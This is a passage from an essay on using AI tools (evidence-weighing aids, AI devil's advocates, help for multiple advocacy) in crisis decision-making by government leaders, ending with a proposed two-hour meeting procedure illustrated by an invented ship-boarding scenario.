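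Miller's example is an aid for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three plausible diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor can open any of them to see which features support it and which count against it. In a crisis, a leader could ask a similar aid for the evidence for and against a blockade, and then an air strike.

Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists as part of the case for this approach. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, but those who simply kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that leaders may not need to hold back their first idea if they test it seriously.

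Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which the approach improved accuracy and reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary recommendations, though people also ignored good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence. Miller had already acknowledged that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

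*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared several designs with 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a text. It measured how well they distinguished texts with the theme from those without it, and how readily they answered yes. The second measure matters because people can be equally accurate but make very different errors. Suppose analysts are right 80% of the time with either of two warning systems, and half the cases they judge are real attacks. With the first system, they miss 10% of attacks and raise the alarm in 30% of harmless cases. With the second, these figures are reversed. A government using the first system could be much more likely to start a war by mistake.

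Evaluative AI lets leaders choose which options to examine, which is also its main weakness here, because a leader who never thinks of a blockade will never ask for the evidence on it. Miller allows the software to suggest options or filter out unlikely ones, but filtering brings back the problem Talbert describes. A language model can also write a fluent case for almost any plan, so two columns of equal length may make a weak option look as good as a strong one.

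### Assigning AI to object

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews evidence that people argue weakly for positions they don't hold. Software can raise objections as often as the group asks, with no career at risk. The same paper describes an experiment in which a language model challenged groups making predictions about risk and improved their decisions under some conditions. It notes that such research has mostly used tasks with checkable answers, which crises seldom have.

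These models' instructions limit what they can add. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose among job applicants. Under the prompt, the model must identify the group's favorite, pick a rival and argue for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts. This could revive a neglected option, as Thompson did for the blockade. But the model picks the rival from the candidates already under discussion, so it would not introduce a new one. A version for crises would need a separate instruction to look for options that are not on the list.

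An AI that raises objections may help people who are reluctant to disagree with a superior. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said the AI's objections made holding a different opinion feel less lonely. Others doubted that the effect on decisions was worth the effort. The paper suggests that moderate challenge improves a group's thinking, while too much overloads people and makes them stop using the tool. Two related projects, *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), also use AI to support people in the minority.

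During the Vietnam War, officials came to treat their in-house critics as part of the routine, and could tell themselves they had heard the other side. An AI that objects to everything would be even easier to ignore. Leaders may take an objection more seriously when it comes from someone who believes it and has something to lose by raising it.

### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed a system for presidents to hear from real supporters of each option. Under this system, the president must make sure that the relevant options have advocates, from outside the government if necessary. Advocates who lack staff, information or influence must get help, so that the strongest department does not win by default. Someone must watch for failures in the process and correct them before they affect the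 choice.

George gave this last job to the national security adviser, who would act as a neutral "custodian" of the process. The custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend it in public, carry it out or protect the president's political power. McGeorge Bundy's case shows how hard this is, because he was national security adviser in October 1962 and the air strike option was also known as the Bundy plan.

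AI could help most with the second requirement. A diplomat with no planning staff could use it to work out an inspection proposal in as much detail as the Pentagon's plan for boarding the ship. It could also give advocates better information. According to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, officials argued vigorously in 1954 over whether to intervene at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had surrounded a French garrison, but none had an adequate analysis to argue from. If only the richest departments have good AI, however, AI will increase the inequality that George wanted to correct.

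Multiple advocacy also depends on disagreement among advisers. Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examined four foreign policy decisions from President Carter's first two years, when practice came close to George's model. Multiple advocacy did not produce several options when the advisers broadly agreed. In those cases, the custodian could improve the process by joining the debate, which George had advised against. An AI could instead draft the case for a missing option, leaving the custodian neutral, but someone would still have to take that case seriously.

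The evidence for multiple advocacy comes from case studies. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review of three decades of research, concluded that the system's practices had helped governments find avoidable errors. It also found that governments had applied them unevenly, which made the system hard to evaluate. George expected crises to strain multiple advocacy just when leaders needed it most, and cited simulations in which a crisis reduced both the search for alternatives and the number considered.

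Staff can also satisfy the rules with "straw man" options that nobody wants. A useful check, which George takes from the psychologist Norman Maier, is to require a group to find a second solution after it has settled on the first. If the group cannot describe an alternative it would really carry out, its other options were probably straw men.

### A procedure for a two-hour meeting

The procedure below combines these ideas. Suppose the suspect Chinese ship will reach port on Thursday, and a leader meets eight advisers on Monday. An official who is not advocating a plan runs the meeting. Staff outside the room have asked two AI systems for options, using different questions and without telling either system what the leader thinks.

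| Minutes | What the group does | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The official explains the problem, the real deadline and what is still unknown. The AI's assessment stays closed. | Partly. Judging first protected trainee teachers from bad AI advice. |
| 10–20 | Everyone privately writes down options without ranking them. | Partly. Separate lists did better than discussion in a guessing task. |
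| 20–35 | Staff merge the lists and add the AI's options, with one rejected option of each kind and the reason for rejecting it. | No. Players in the Taiwan exercise said they would have considered such additions. |
| 35–45 | The group chooses four or five options of different kinds, including waiting. | No. The case for a short list rests on a simple model. |
| 45–80 | One adviser argues for each option, with equal time and equal help from AI. The others ask for evidence against it. | Partly. Case studies support advocacy, but experiments on AI evidence are mixed. |
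| 80–95 | The leader names a favorite. The AI makes the case for a rival, and the group says what it would do if the favorite were impossible. | Partly. AI objections improved some decisions with checkable answers. |
| 95–110 | The leader decides and writes one sentence on why the choice is better than the next best option. | No. |
| 110–120 | The official records which other options remain open, and until when. | No. |

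In this example, the advisers might write 30 entries that staff merge into nine options, five of them ways of boarding the ship. The AI systems add an option that nobody had written down, which is to ask the port to refuse the ship entry. The group keeps the best boarding plan, the port request, an inspection by agreement with China, and waiting for Tuesday's photographs. The leader prefers boarding until the group has to say what it would do if boarding were impossible. Most advisers say they would ask the port to refuse entry, and someone points out that the navy could still board on Wednesday if the port said no. The leader orders the request and keeps the boarding team ready.

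This invented example shows how the steps fit together, but real advisers might use the same two hours to defend the boarding plan. No one has tested the whole sequence, and the steps could interfere with one another. Advisers who have argued for an option for several minutes may find it harder to give up, and a leader who names a favorite at minute 80 may silence the people who disagree.

If the group has only half an hour, it could still keep the private lists and ask what it would do if its favorite option were impossible. Together these might take ten minutes. The lists protect ideas that the AI's options might crowd out, and the question makes the group seriously consider carrying out at least one alternative.
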